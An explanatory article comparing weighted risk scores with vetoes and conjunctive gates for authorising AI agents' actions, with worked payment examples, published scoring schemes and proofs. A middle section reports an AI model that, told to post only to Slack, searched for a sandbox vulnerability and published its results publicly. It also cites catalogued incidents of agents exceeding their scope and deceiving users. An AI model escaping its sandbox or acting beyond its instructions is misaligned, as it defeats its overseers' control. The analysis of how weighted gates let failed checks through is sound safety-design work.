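# Weighted risk scores and vetoes in authorising the actions of AI agents

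## What does it mean to authorise an agent's action by several criteria?

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model pursues a goal by taking actions as well as writing text. It acts through tools, which are functions that other programs provide for tasks such as sending an email, running a command or paying an invoice. Action authorisation is the decision, made before execution, whether to allow an action the agent proposes.

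A system that decides whether to authorise an agent's action usually judges the action in several respects, called criteria. These might include whether the agent has authority for the action, whether anyone can undo it afterwards, and whether the evidence behind it is recent and sound. An action can do well on one criterion and badly on another, but the system must return a single verdict, so it needs a rule for turning several ratings into one decision. A weighted average lets good ratings make up for a bad one and a veto does not, so the two rules can lead to different decisions on the same action with the same ratings.

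### Between the proposal and the act

A language model acts on a bank account or database by producing a tool call, a structured request that names a function and supplies its arguments, such as the payee, amount and currency of a payment. The software around the model receives the request, executes it and returns the result. Authorisation belongs between the request and its execution. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, takes this moment as its unit of analysis and distinguishes authorisation from authentication, which establishes who is asking. A valid credential shows that a request comes from the accounts department's agent, but not that the agent may make this payment, for this person, as part of this task.

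A specification called the Open Agent Passport gives a concrete version of the procedure. Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, writing from the company APort Technologies, describes a hook in the agent's framework that suspends every tool call until a verdict comes back. The checks run in a fixed order:

1. The agent's credential must be active.
2. The credential must list the capability that the call needs.
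3. A policy for that capability must exist.
4. The agent must have the level of verification that the policy demands.
5. The call must break none of the policy's rules, such as a limit on the amount.

The procedure denies a call as soon as it fails one of the five checks. A call that passes all five goes to a human if the credential requires approval, and otherwise it executes. The reference implementation does not yet include the referral to a human. The sample credential allows payments of up to $5,000 each and $25,000 a day. The evaluation does not use a language model, so the same inputs always give the same verdict.

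Each of these checks is a gate that an action must pass before it is executed. A gate's position affects what it can do. Surapani and colleagues point out that a guard close to the model has information about the task but little power to enforce its decisions, since the agent may reach the tool by another route. A check at the resource, such as one on a bank's server, is hard to bypass, but it often receives only the credential and no information about the task.

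The simplest set of verdicts is to execute the action, refer it to a human or refuse it. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of whether language models know when to ask before acting, uses four verdicts because it separates a missing permission from a missing fact: act, ask for authorisation, request information or refuse. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a working platform for scientific computing on which agents edit files in the user's own workflow and data directories without asking. A write anywhere else in the home directory always needs the user's approval, because it could change the agent's own permissions. Submitting a workflow also needs approval, even for users who have switched off confirmation for routine commands, and this requirement depends on the class of the action, not on a rating.

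A hold is any outcome other than execution, whether a refusal, a deferral or a referral to a person. It need not be final. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) gives the example of an agent that prepares a medication order from an outdated list of the patient's medicines. The list fails one gate, so the system fetches a current list and tries again, and a second gate then sends the order to a clinician. *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems* (Lavi, 2026) also treats non-action as a proper result of the procedure, not an error.

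### One payment and two verdicts

Suppose an agent in a company's accounts department proposes a large payment to a new supplier. A separate system gives the proposal a risk score on each of four criteria, from 0 for no concern to 1 for the worst case.

| Criterion | What lies behind the score | Risk score | Below a ceiling of 0.6? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | The agent's role covers supplier payments of this size | 0.1 | Yes |
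| Payee verification | Nobody has confirmed that the bank account belongs to the supplier | 0.9 | No |
| Budget | The department has the money | 0.2 | Yes |
| Freshness of evidence | The invoice and the order are recent | 0.1 | Yes |

One way to reach a verdict is to multiply each score by a weight and add up the results. With weights w that sum to 1 and risk scores r, the combined score is

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + w₄r₄.

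The system refuses the action if the weighted risk score R reaches a refusal threshold. With equal weights of 0.25, the payment's score is 0.325. The company's threshold is 0.5, so the system allows the payment.

The other way is to give each criterion a ceiling and authorise the action only if no criterion is breached. A criterion is breached when its risk score is at or above its ceiling. If every ceiling is 0.6, a score of 0.9 on payee verification is a breach, and the payment is not authorised. A ceiling turns a score into a gate, which an action either passes or fails. Many gates don't use a score at all, such as a check that a supplier is on the approved list. The rule that authorises an action only if it passes every gate is a conjunction.

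The average is a compensatory rule, meaning that good scores on some criteria can offset a bad score on another. The conjunction is non-compensatory, so any criterion, including payee verification, has a veto: a breach of it stops authorisation however good the other scores are.

The ceilings can allow an action that the average would refuse, so they are not just a stricter version of it. A payment that scores 0.59 on all four criteria stays under every ceiling and goes through, although its average of 0.59 is over the refusal threshold. The ceilings miss this accumulation of mediocre scores, but they catch a single bad score, which the average can miss.

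The rules also treat missing information differently. If nobody has run the payee check and the system averages the other three scores, the result drops from 0.325 to about 0.133, so the payment looks safer because a check is missing. Giving the missing check the worst possible score does not make the rule adequate at these weights, since the average then rises only to 0.35. Gates can be fail-closed, meaning that a missing or unknown result counts as a failed check. Uchibeke has the system deny a call when the authorisation service is unavailable, and Zabolotnii lets each gate return pass, fail or unknown, with unknown blocking the action as a failure does.

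At least one vendor's documentation uses a weighted average. Its introductory example, cited by Zabolotnii, quarantines a message once a weighted sum of three probabilities reaches 0.6. A message with a 0.85 probability of being a request for someone's credentials scores 0.38 if nothing else is wrong with it, which is too low for quarantine or even human review. Another guide from the same vendor instead sets a separate threshold for each hazard.

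### Preferences and required conditions

The distinction between the two kinds of rule comes from the study of how people choose, where compensation is the normal assumption. Multiattribute utility theory, the standard formal treatment of choices with conflicting objectives, represents a person's preferences by a sum of weighted values, as *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) notes, citing Keeney and Raiffa (1976). Someone looking for a flat may accept a longer journey to work for a lower rent, and the weights represent how much of one they would give up for the other. *Machine Learning Meets Microeconomics* (2017) traces the older conjunctive rule to Coombs (1951) and Dawes (1964), and gives the example of a person who will only consider homes below a certain rent and within a certain distance of work.

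According to *Should Optimal Designers Worry About Consideration?* (2015), people use such cut-offs to eliminate options when a task is complex, time is short or information is hard to obtain. In that setting, however, both rules describe people's preferences. A tenant can be willing or unwilling to trade distance for rent without making a mistake.

Defenders of vetoes argue that compensation between criteria works differently when the decision is whether to authorise an action. Zabolotnii writes that compensation in models of choice is "a claim about preference", but where the criteria are safety conditions, it allows one condition's satisfaction to license another's violation. Lavi makes the point in terms of feasibility. The required conditions define a region of permissible actions, and an action outside that region does not become permissible by scoring well. The supplier payment shows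 why this argument has some force. Neither money in the budget nor a recent invoice is evidence that the account number is right. If the account belongs to a fraudster, low scores on the other three criteria do not reduce the loss.

The question is whether the criteria are preferences, which a decision-maker may trade off, or conditions that must each hold. A formal argument alone cannot settle this. *Cognitive Admission Control* (2026) states as a proposition that compensatory scores, other than those built to behave like a conjunction, can bypass a required condition, but the proposition assumes that the condition is required. Lavi also takes the list of required conditions as given and leaves its content to each domain. Someone still has to decide, for example, that payee verification belongs on the list and that the supplier's delivery time does not.

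Treating a criterion as a condition is least plausible when the criterion is a matter of degree. *A characterization of lexicographic preferences* (2021) examines an especially strict non-compensatory rule, under which a person compares options on the most important attribute and looks at the next one only in case of a tie. The rule is unreasonable when options differ only slightly on the first attribute, because that difference then outweighs any advantage on the rest. The objection is weaker when the difference is large. Ceilings have a similar problem with small differences. If the ceiling is 0.6, a payee score of 0.61 stops the payment and a score of 0.59 does not, though hardly anyone could defend that distinction, especially when the scores are estimates. The problem does not arise for a score of 0.9. It also hardly arises when the criterion is essentially a yes-or-no matter, such as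 whether anyone telephoned the supplier to confirm the account, and this is where treating a criterion as a condition is most plausible.

A designer can treat different criteria differently. Surapani and colleagues want fixed checks for non-negotiable constraints, such as a ban on sending personal data to an outside domain without explicit approval. They would use the risk score only to decide whether an otherwise permitted action needs extra approval or closer logging. *From Proposal to Verified Effect* (2026) applies a similar division to a different decision, whether to put a new version of an agent into service. It warns that a weighted score might let a gain in speed or accuracy offset an authorisation failure, so it makes authorisation and safety, among others, "protected dimensions" on which the new version may not get worse, and uses the overall score only for reporting.

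A mixed scheme of this kind depends on fixing the role of each criterion before scoring. *5W1H+Which* (2026), a paper on judging whether an agent has completed its task, requires the policy to specify in advance which conditions are required, which are optional and which are non-compensable, and it does not let the agent's own explanation determine these roles. The same precaution makes sense for payments. Otherwise, a manager who wants the supplier paid today could easily decide, after seeing the 0.9 score, that payee verification was only a preference.

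### Agents outside their authority in 2026

These questions have become practical because agents now have many more ways to act. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that appeared in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share that take actions rather than only look things up. Those actions include payments. Google's Agent Payments Protocol records the information presented to each party to a purchase. These records can help in a later dispute, but authorisation has to come before the purchase. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes the protocol as no help when an agent buys something that its user did not approve.

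AI agents sometimes act against their users' intentions. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, lists 44 incidents in which agents clearly did so. In 25 of them, the agent both overstepped its scope and acted deceptively. The catalogue covers only known cases, so it doesn't show how often agents behave this way.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) recounts one such episode from internal testing. A model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but it followed the contest's rules, which call for results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The sandbox, the closed environment in which the model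 ran, should have blocked outside access. The model spent an hour looking for a vulnerability, found one and published its work. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in their own record entries.

An assessor would have rated that action highly on the quality of the work, but it failed outright on authority and turned out badly on reversibility. A generous average might let through an action with ratings like these. The episode does not show that a veto would have prevented it, however, because OpenAI reports no scores on separate criteria, and the model got out through a hole in the sandbox, which was itself supposed to be an absolute barrier. A rule for combining ratings has no effect on an action that never reaches the check. Even for actions that do reach it, OpenAI notes that many controls judge one action at a time, while over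 hours or days a model can take a series of individually acceptable steps towards an outcome that nobody would have approved.

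## When can good scores offset a failed criterion?

In a weighted sum, good scores can offset a failed criterion if the most that criterion can add is below the refusal threshold. A criterion that can reach the threshold on its own has a veto. In the supplier payment, payee verification can add at most 0.25 and the threshold is 0.5, so the system refuses a payment that completely fails payee verification only if other criteria add at least 0.25.

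### Weighted scores in published schemes

Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, propose a framework of that name for rating an agent's actions. A language model or a person scores an action from 0 to 1 on dimensions such as consent, privacy and reversibility. It does so separately for each relevant context, such as an untrusted website or an unverified user. The framework averages the scores within each dimension, weights the dimensions by importance and puts the result on a scale from 0 to 100:

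γ = 100 × (u₁r₁ + u₂r₂ + … + uₙrₙ) / (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ),

where r is the average score on a dimension and u is its weight. In the sample bands, a score below 30 brings automatic approval, a score from 30 to 60 brings safeguards that depend on how the risk is distributed, and a higher score sends the action to a human.

In the worked example, a web agent is about to submit a sign-up form containing personal data. The action scores 0.80 on consent, 0.72 on autonomy and 0.55 on reversibility. Its overall score is 58, just under the threshold of 60 at which one of the framework's sample rules blocks an action, so the agent must confirm the email address with the user and verify the user's identity before submitting the form.

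The weights matter more when the risk is concentrated in one category. Satta Chiris and Mishra suggest, as one possible split, weighting universal dimensions at 50%, field-specific dimensions at 40% and action-specific risks at 10%. An action with the worst possible score on every action-specific risk, and no concern elsewhere, would then score 10, well inside the band for automatic approval.

An average risk score also falls when someone adds a criterion on which the action scores low. On AURA's scale the supplier payment scores 32.5, just above the range for automatic approval. If the company adds a fifth criterion of equal weight, such as whether the invoice is in a supported currency, and the payment scores 0.1 on it, the total drops to 28. The payment then qualifies for automatic approval, although nobody has checked the bank account.

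AURA has a second measure that can reveal this, a concentration figure between 0 and 100. It is calculated as 200σ, where σ² is the weighted variance of the scores. For the five-criterion payment, the figure is about 62. Satta Chiris and Mishra interpret a low score with a high variance as a sign that one or two items dominate the remaining risk, and recommend reviewing those items. Variance is also one of the signals that can send a case to a human.

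However, the sample bands use only γ, and the framework sets no variance at which automatic approval stops. The variance also depends on the weights. If a criterion with 1% of the weight has the worst possible score and all the others score zero, the concentration figure is only about 20. A company that wants certainty on one criterion would do better to use AURA's separate rules, which usually override the other safeguards and can, for example, block a high-value transfer.

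*Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) specifies a protocol that adds points instead of averaging. Each request starts with a baseline for the kind of action and gains points for the sensitivity of the resource, the circumstances of the request, the agent's recent history and unusual patterns of use, up to a maximum total of 100. In the example values, a payment starts at 35 and a read at 0. A sensitive resource adds 15 points, a restricted one 45 and a recent denial 20. For an agent with the standard level of autonomy, the protocol approves a request with up to 39 points, refers one with 40 to 69 to a human and denies anything higher.

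A new criterion that adds no points does not lower this score, because the protocol does not divide by the number of criteria. Good results can still offset a bad one by keeping the rest of the total low. An agent with a recent denial may read a public resource, because the total is 20, but a payment by the same agent involving that resource would score 55 and go to a human.

The restricted class, by contrast, adds 45 points, which is enough to prevent automatic approval whatever the other factors are. In this additive scheme, that one criterion therefore works as a veto on execution without review. None of the example values reaches 70 alone, so none can cause an outright denial by itself.

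Fernandez also sets rules that no score can offset, so the sum determines the outcome only for requests that these rules don't block. Three denials within ten minutes start a cooldown, during which the protocol blocks the agent's requests regardless of their score. The protocol always denies requests from an agent at autonomy level 0, and it rejects a request with an invalid signature before considering the content.

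The Skill Agentic Risk Score rates skills, not single actions. A skill is a reusable package of instructions, and often code, that an agent can install and use. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems*, have a language model score each skill from 0 to 3 on five dimensions:

- instruction fidelity risk, or how easily outside text can divert the skill from its purpose (weight 2)
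- data gravity, the sensitivity of the data it can reach (weight 1.5)
- action irreversibility (weight 1.5)
- blast radius, the number of people or systems that a successful attack would affect (weight 2)
- chain amplification, or how much more dangerous the skill becomes in combination with others (weight 2)

The weights add up to 9, so the largest weighted sum is 27, and dividing by 2.7 gives a scale from 0 to 10. A score of up to 3.9 means "Benign", 4.0 to 6.9 means "Suspicious", and 7.0 or more means "Malicious". The formula and these cut-offs give the following results when some dimensions have their worst value and the rest are zero.

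| Dimensions at the worst value | Lowest score | Highest score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.67 | 2.22 | Benign |
| Two | 3.33 | 4.44 | Benign or Suspicious |
| Three | 5.56 | 6.67 | Suspicious |
| Four | 7.78 | 8.33 | Malicious |
| Five | 10 | 10 | Malicious |

No single dimension can make a skill "Suspicious", even at its worst value. Seven of the ten possible pairs of worst values still leave the skill "Benign", because a pair reaches the required 4.0 only if both dimensions have weight 2. Three worst values are never enough to make it "Malicious".

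In the benchmark, a skill labelled "Suspicious" becomes a candidate for a test run in a sandbox, while one labelled "Benign" does not. The final verdict of "Malicious" also requires a record of harmful behaviour from that run, so a skill cannot be judged malicious on its score alone.

The score is designed not to escalate easily. *SkillVetBench*, a companion paper (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026), explains that several dimensions have to align before it does. The paper calls the weights a design choice and recommends the score mainly for ranking skills. Letting good scores offset bad ones is reasonable for that purpose. A skill that permanently deletes confidential messages from its user's own mailbox, but is otherwise harmless, might score 3 for irreversibility, 2 for data gravity and 0 for everything else. Its overall score would be 2.78, and "Benign" seems a fair description of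 a tool that does what its user asks. The same calculation would be a poor way to decide whether an agent may delete a particular message, because the five dimensions don't include the user's authority for the deletion and low scores elsewhere can offset its permanence.

The vendor example in Zabolotnii's paper is harder to justify because its score directly determines what happens to a message. The message that probably requests credentials is not quarantined because that hazard has a weight of only 0.45. Even a certain request would score 0.45, below the threshold of 0.6. The other two hazards have weights of 0.30 and 0.25, so a message certain to present both would score 0.55 and would not be quarantined either.

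### Lavi's theorem and its missing assumption

Lavi argues for a more general conclusion, that no compensatory score can do the work of a set of required conditions. Lavi's signals are favourable ones, from 0 to 1, so the system allows an action when their weighted sum is high enough:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ θ,

where θ is an admission threshold. The alternative is the Right-to-Act rule, a conjunction of the required conditions. According to the theorem, the two rules are not equivalent when at least one required condition must hold individually.

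The proof constructs an action that the weighted sum allows and the conjunction does not. The action fails required condition k, but its other signals are favourable enough for their weighted sum to reach the threshold θ without k. In a corollary called "no weighting repair", Lavi states that no choice of weights can guarantee the required conditions unless the designer turns the score into an explicit system of hard constraints.

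But the other signals may be unable to reach θ. Each is at most 1, so together they contribute at most the sum of their weights. If θ is larger than that sum, the action in the proof does not exist.

*One Gate Is Not Enough* (Besanson, 2026), a paper on combining several checks on an agent's actions, gives a simple example with three safety scores from 0 to 1, each with a weight of 1, and an admission threshold of 2.5. An action with three perfect scores has a total of 3 and goes ahead. An action with a zero on any criterion has a total of at most 2, so the system stops it. A zero on any criterion is therefore a veto, although the rule is an ordinary sum.

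Lavi's theorem is false as a statement about all weighted scores. Suppose the three signals are the pass/fail results of three required conditions. Of the eight possible combinations of results, both rules allow only the one with three passes. Besanson had made a similar mistake in an earlier draft, which claimed that any strictly increasing score that lets some action through must let a failed one through. An independent review refuted that claim with the same example.

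The corollary fails for the same reason. Its proof treats any positive contribution from the other signals as enough to compensate for the failed condition. In Besanson's example, the other two signals contribute 2, which is positive but not enough.

Lavi could reply that a threshold of 2.5 has already turned the sum into a system of hard constraints, which is the exception the corollary allows. On that reading the corollary is true but of little use to a designer, because it means only that a sum guarantees the required conditions when it has been set up to guarantee them.

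The theorem holds for any system in which the other signals can reach the threshold and an action with that combination of signals can occur. The supplier payment is one example. With safety scores, the three criteria other than payee verification can contribute up to 0.75, and the payment needs only a little more than 0.5. Lavi correctly describes a common fault in weighted scores, but a designer still needs to know which scores have it.

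### The exact condition for pass/fail signals

Zabolotnii gives an exact answer for signals that are either 0 or 1, where 1 means that a check has found a problem. The conjunction refuses an action if any signal is 1. The weighted rule refuses it if

w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ ≥ τ,

where the m are the signals, the w are positive weights and τ is the refusal threshold. If every combination of signals can occur, the two rules agree on every action if and only if τ is greater than zero and no greater than the smallest weight.

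The proof has two parts.

1. Suppose that τ lies in this range. An action with no problems scores 0, which is below τ, so both rules allow it. An action with at least one problem scores at least the weight of that problem, which is at least τ, so both rules refuse it.
2. Suppose that τ lies outside the range. If τ is zero or negative, the weighted rule refuses even an action with no problems, which the conjunction allows. If τ is greater than some weight, an action whose only problem has that weight scores less than τ. The weighted rule allows it and the conjunction refuses it.

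For the supplier payment with pass/fail signals and equal weights, the condition is met only if the threshold is 0.25 or lower. At a threshold of 0.5, the system refuses only after two breaches. In the vendor's example, the smallest weight is 0.25, less than half the threshold of 0.6.

The second part of the proof needs an action with exactly one problem, and Zabolotnii explicitly assumes that each signal is the only one raised in some case. If problems always came in pairs, a threshold of 0.5 with weights of 0.25 would work. A company might find that pattern in its past payments, but it would be unwise to rely on it, because a fraudster who can produce a plausible invoice within budget has good reason to leave only one thing wrong.

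The condition also gives a correct version of "no weighting repair". If n weights add up to 1, the smallest cannot exceed 1/n, so every criterion can have a veto only if the refusal threshold is 1/n or lower. With four criteria the limit is 0.25, so at a threshold of 0.5 no set of weights gives all four a veto. The designer has to lower the threshold or let the weights add up to more than 1, which has the same effect.

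This limit applies to the Skill Agentic Risk Score. A dimension at its worst value can raise the score to 4.0 out of 10 by itself only if it has at least 40% of the total weight, and no more than two dimensions can have that much. In the companion paper, Hossain and colleagues test equal weights, which lower the score of the average skill that plants false information in an agent's memory only from 6.65 to 6.59. But that average skill has fairly similar values on all five dimensions, which is when the choice of weights matters least, so the test provides little evidence about a skill with one extreme value.

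A weighted sum that meets Zabolotnii's condition loses most of its appeal, because the weights no longer affect authorisation. Once every weight is at least as large as the threshold, changing one from 0.3 to 0.6 alters no decision. The weights may still help to rank refused actions or explain a refusal.

The arrangement is also easy to break by accident. Suppose a company has four equal weights of 0.25 and a threshold of 0.25, so that every criterion has a veto. Later it adds a fifth criterion and reduces all the weights to 0.2 to keep their sum at 1. If the threshold stays at 0.25, none of the five criteria has a veto. A conjunction avoids this problem because adding a gate doesn't change the existing ones.

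The two rules can agree and both be wrong. Zabolotnii points out that if every check misses a problem, both rules allow the action, and if a check raises a false alarm, both refuse it. The proposition concerns only how a system combines the results of its checks.

### The same condition for safety scores

Besanson replaced the mistaken claim in the earlier draft with a lemma about weighted sums of safety scores. It uses the largest total that an action can reach with a zero on one criterion. If W is the sum of all the weights, that total is W − wⱼ when the zero is on criterion j, because the best the action can do is score 1 on all the others. The total is largest when the zero falls on the criterion with the smallest weight, so define

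L* = W − (smallest weight).

Some action that scores zero on a criterion will go ahead if and only if the admission threshold θ is at most L*. If θ ≤ L*, an action that scores zero on the criterion with the smallest weight and 1 on all the others goes ahead, because its total is L*. If θ > L*, no action with a zero can reach θ. Besanson lists the general proof as awaiting human review and reports a computer check for three criteria only, but the argument relies only on the fact that no score exceeds 1.

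In the three-score example, W is 3 and the smallest weight is 1, so L* is 2. A threshold of 2.5 is above L*, which means a zero on any score stops the action.

To compare the lemma with Zabolotnii's proposition, turn each safety score s into a risk score r = 1 − s. The weighted risk R is then W − S. An action goes ahead when S ≥ θ, which is the same as R ≤ W − θ. All vetoes hold when θ > W − (smallest weight), or in terms of risk, when

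W − θ < (smallest weight).

This is almost Zabolotnii's condition, with W − θ in place of the refusal threshold. Zabolotnii allows the threshold to equal the smallest weight and Besanson does not, because an action that lands exactly on the threshold goes ahead under Besanson's rule, whereas the system refuses it under Zabolotnii's.

Converting a safety threshold into a risk threshold can change the decision for an action that scores exactly at the threshold. With three weights of 1 and an admission threshold of 2, an action with safety scores of 0, 1 and 1 totals exactly 2 and is allowed. Its weighted risk is 1, so a programmer who rewrites the rule as "refuse when the risk is 1 or more" would block it. The correct conversion is "refuse when the risk is more than 1". In systems with pass/fail signals and round-number weights, totals equal the threshold often enough for this to deserve a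 test case.

The lemma ensures that no action with a zero score can pass, but not that any other action can. In the same example, a threshold of 3.5 would satisfy the lemma by refusing every action. For the sum to match the conjunction on pass/fail signals, θ must also be at most W, so that an action with perfect scores can pass. This corresponds to the requirement that Zabolotnii's refusal threshold be greater than zero.

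A more serious limit is that the lemma covers only scores of exactly zero. Besanson's system gives each check five possible outcomes: admit (1), substitute (0.75), degrade (0.5), escalate (0.25) and block (0). The first three let the action run, sometimes after changing it, and the last two hold it. The lemma therefore does not cover escalation, which holds the action but scores above zero. With three weights of 1 and a threshold of 2.1, a block always stops the action, but one escalation and two admits total 2.25, so the action runs without the human review that one check required.

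Raising the threshold does not solve the problem. Three substitutions also total 2.25, and each of them lets the action run. The sum is the same for a combination of scores that should let the action run and one that should not, so no threshold can separate them.

### Why the match fails for graded scores

The tie between three substitutions and one escalation is one case of a general fact about sums of graded scores. Zabolotnii states that the proposition does not cover continuous signals, and Besanson's lemma covers only zeros. The proof below is derived from the definitions of the two rules and does not come from either paper.

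Suppose there are at least two criteria, each with a positive weight w and a positive ceiling c, and risk scores can take any value from 0 to 1. The conjunction refuses an action if any score breaches its ceiling, and the weighted rule refuses an action if its weighted risk is τ or more. No value of τ makes the two rules agree on every action.

1. Consider the mildest possible breach of criterion i, with a score exactly at the ceiling cᵢ and zero everywhere else. Its weighted risk is wᵢcᵢ. To stop this breach on every criterion, τ must be no greater than the smallest of these products. Call the smallest product m. A threshold of m or lower does stop every breach, since any breach adds at least m to the sum.
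2. Now consider an action whose score on every criterion is half the ceiling. It breaches nothing, so the conjunction authorises it. Its weighted risk is half the sum of all the products wᵢcᵢ. There are at least two products and each is at least m, so half their sum is at least m. A threshold of m or lower therefore refuses this action.

Any threshold low enough to stop every breach therefore refuses some actions that breach nothing, and any higher threshold lets at least one breach through. If there is only one criterion, the second step fails, and the two rules agree when τ = wc.

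In the supplier payment, each weight is 0.25 and each ceiling is 0.6, so weight times ceiling is 0.15 for every criterion. A threshold of 0.15 stops every breach, but it also refuses a payment that scores 0.2 on every criterion, a third of the ceiling. Suppose the company has confirmed the supplier's bank account, so the payee verification score falls from 0.9 to 0.1, but the invoice is a few weeks old and scores 0.25 for freshness. With authority at 0.1 and budget at 0.2, the average is 0.1625, and the system refuses a payment that few accountants would question.

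Unequal weights would not help, because equal weights already allow the highest threshold that stops every breach. If four weights add up to 1, at least one is 0.25 or less, so at least one product is 0.15 or less.

A company worried about needless refusals could instead choose a threshold that never refuses a payment with all its scores below the ceilings. The weighted risk of such a payment can be arbitrarily close to 0.6, the sum of the products, so the threshold has to be at least 0.6. That threshold would easily allow a payment that fails one criterion completely and has a weighted risk of 0.25. A threshold between 0.15 and 0.6 allows some payments that exceed a ceiling and refuses some that are below every ceiling. The company's threshold of 0.5 is in this range, which is why it allows the payment that scores 0.9 on payee verification and refuses the one that scores 0.59 on every criterion.

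The second of those decisions may be right. Four scores of 0.59 may be a good reason to stop a payment, and a company that thinks so has a reason to keep a weighted sum as well as its ceilings. The proof shows only that the sum cannot replace the ceilings.

The proof does not apply to pass/fail signals, because they have no value halfway to the ceiling. Graded scores can be exempt too if they behave almost like pass/fail signals. With n equally weighted criteria and a common ceiling c, a threshold of c/n matches the conjunction as long as unbreached criteria always score below c/n. For the payment, this means that every criterion must score either below 0.15 or at least 0.6. With ten criteria and the same ceiling, the 0.15 limit falls to 0.06. A check that looks up a supplier in a register might produce scores this clear-cut, but a language model's estimate of the evidence's soundness probably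 would not.

A designer can also put the scores into this form by comparing each one with its ceiling and adding up only the resulting zeros and ones. Zabolotnii's condition then applies and a low enough threshold gives an exact match, but the comparisons with the ceilings have already determined the decision before anything is added.

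## Which rules give a single criterion a veto?

If comparing each score with a ceiling can settle a decision before the scores are added, a designer who wants a veto can leave out the sum. Decision theory has several rules that work without one, most of them decades old. They differ in how bad a score must be before the other scores can't offset it, and not all of them give every criterion a veto.

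### Rules without a sum

The conjunction authorises an action if

r₁ < c₁ and r₂ < c₂ and … and rₙ < cₙ,

where each r is a risk score and each c is a ceiling. The rule refuses the supplier payment, whose scores of 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 include a breach on payee verification.

The maximum rule takes the worst score as the combined score,

M = max(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ),

and refuses the action if M reaches the refusal threshold. The payment's combined score is 0.9, so a threshold of 0.5 or 0.6 stops it. When all criteria share one ceiling, this is the conjunction in another form. When the ceilings differ, the designer can divide each score by its ceiling and refuse the action if the largest ratio is 1 or more. The maximum has the advantage of producing a number, which a company can use to sort held actions by urgency, but the number reflects only the worst score. A payment that scores 0.59 on everything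 looks no worse than one with a single 0.59.

Marichal (2009), in *Aggregation functions for decision making*, a survey of ways to combine several values into one, includes a weighted version of the maximum. Each criterion has a weight between 0 and 1, at least one weight equals 1, and the weight is the most that its criterion can contribute:

M = max(min(u₁, r₁), min(u₂, r₂), …, min(uₙ, rₙ)).

Suppose payee verification has a weight of 1, freshness has a weight of 0.4 and the threshold is 0.5. Payee verification then has a veto, and the payment still scores 0.9. Freshness can't cause a refusal, although it could trigger extra logging at a lower threshold. The designer can see from each weight alone whether the criterion has a veto, which isn't possible with a weighted sum.

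Multiplication also produces vetoes. The payment's safety scores are 0.9, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, and their product is 0.0648, so a rule that authorises an action only at 0.5 or more refuses it. A product of numbers between 0 and 1 never exceeds the smallest of them, so any safety score below 0.5 is enough for a refusal. Marichal calls functions with this property conjunctive, since the result can be high only if every value is high. But the product is very sensitive to small risks. Four risk scores of 0.16 mean four safety scores of 0.84, whose product is about 0.498. Ten risk scores of 0.07 mean ten safety scores of 0.93, whose product is about 0.484. The rule refuses both actions.

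### Why the geometric mean lets the payment through

The geometric mean corrects this sensitivity by taking the nth root of the product. For the supplier payment,

G = (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9)^(1/4) ≈ 0.505.

With an admission threshold of 0.5, the system authorises the payment. The geometric mean penalises the bad score more than the ordinary average of the same safety scores, which is 0.675, but not enough to block the payment. Like every mean in Marichal's classification, the geometric mean always lies between the lowest and highest values, and a good score can make up for a bad one.

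Only a safety score of exactly zero makes the whole product zero and so stops the action at every positive threshold. At a particular threshold θ, a score very close to zero also stops the action whatever the other scores are, because they can't exceed 1. With n equally weighted criteria, this happens when the safety score is below θⁿ. At a threshold of 0.5, that limit is 0.0625 for four criteria and about 0.001 for ten, and it approaches zero as the designer adds more.

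A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, but the way programs calculate it can remove this veto. They often use logarithms, and since zero has no logarithm, a programmer may replace it with a small number such as 0.0001. With 20 criteria, an action with one such score and 19 perfect ones has a geometric mean of about 0.63, which is enough for authorisation.

The effect of the geometric mean also depends on whether the scores measure risk or safety. The geometric mean of the payment's risk scores is about 0.21, and a single risk score of zero would reduce it to zero. If a programmer applies the formula to risk instead of safety, any single criterion can clear an action regardless of the other scores.

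### Lexicographic ordering

A lexicographic rule, which looks at a less important criterion only to break a tie, ranks a above b if, for some criterion k,

aᵢ = bᵢ for every criterion i before k, and aₖ < bₖ,

where a and b are lists of risk scores in order of importance. The rule compares options, so the company needs something to compare a single payment with. One possibility is a borderline payment that scores 0.6 on every criterion, with authorisation for any payment that is no worse.

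The verdict then depends on the order of the criteria. If payee verification comes first, 0.9 is worse than 0.6 and the system refuses the supplier payment. If authority comes first, 0.1 is better than 0.6 and the system authorises the payment without checking the bank account. The top criterion has a veto, but it can usually also authorise an action by itself.

The rule works differently with pass/fail results because ties are common. If the borderline payment passes every check, any payment that passes the first criterion ties with it there, and the comparison moves to the next criterion. A payment that fails any criterion is worse than the borderline. The rule therefore refuses exactly the payments that the conjunction refuses, whatever the order of the criteria.

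A variant called leximin compares the two options' worst scores first, whichever criteria they come from, and then the next worst if those are equal. For the supplier payment, the worst scores are 0.9 and 0.6, so leximin refuses the payment. Every criterion can therefore have a veto. Marichal classes leximin as a ranking procedure rather than an aggregation function, because it orders options without scoring them.

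### ELECTRE and its veto threshold

In the mid-1960s, a team at the French consultancy SEMA ran into problems using a weighted sum to work out how firms should choose new activities. The team brought in Bernard Roy as a consultant and devised ELECTRE, a French acronym for "elimination and choice translating reality". ELECTRE uses a vote and a veto instead of letting good scores offset bad ones. One option outranks another if it is at least as good on a sufficiently important set of criteria (the vote) and not unacceptably worse on any criterion (the veto).

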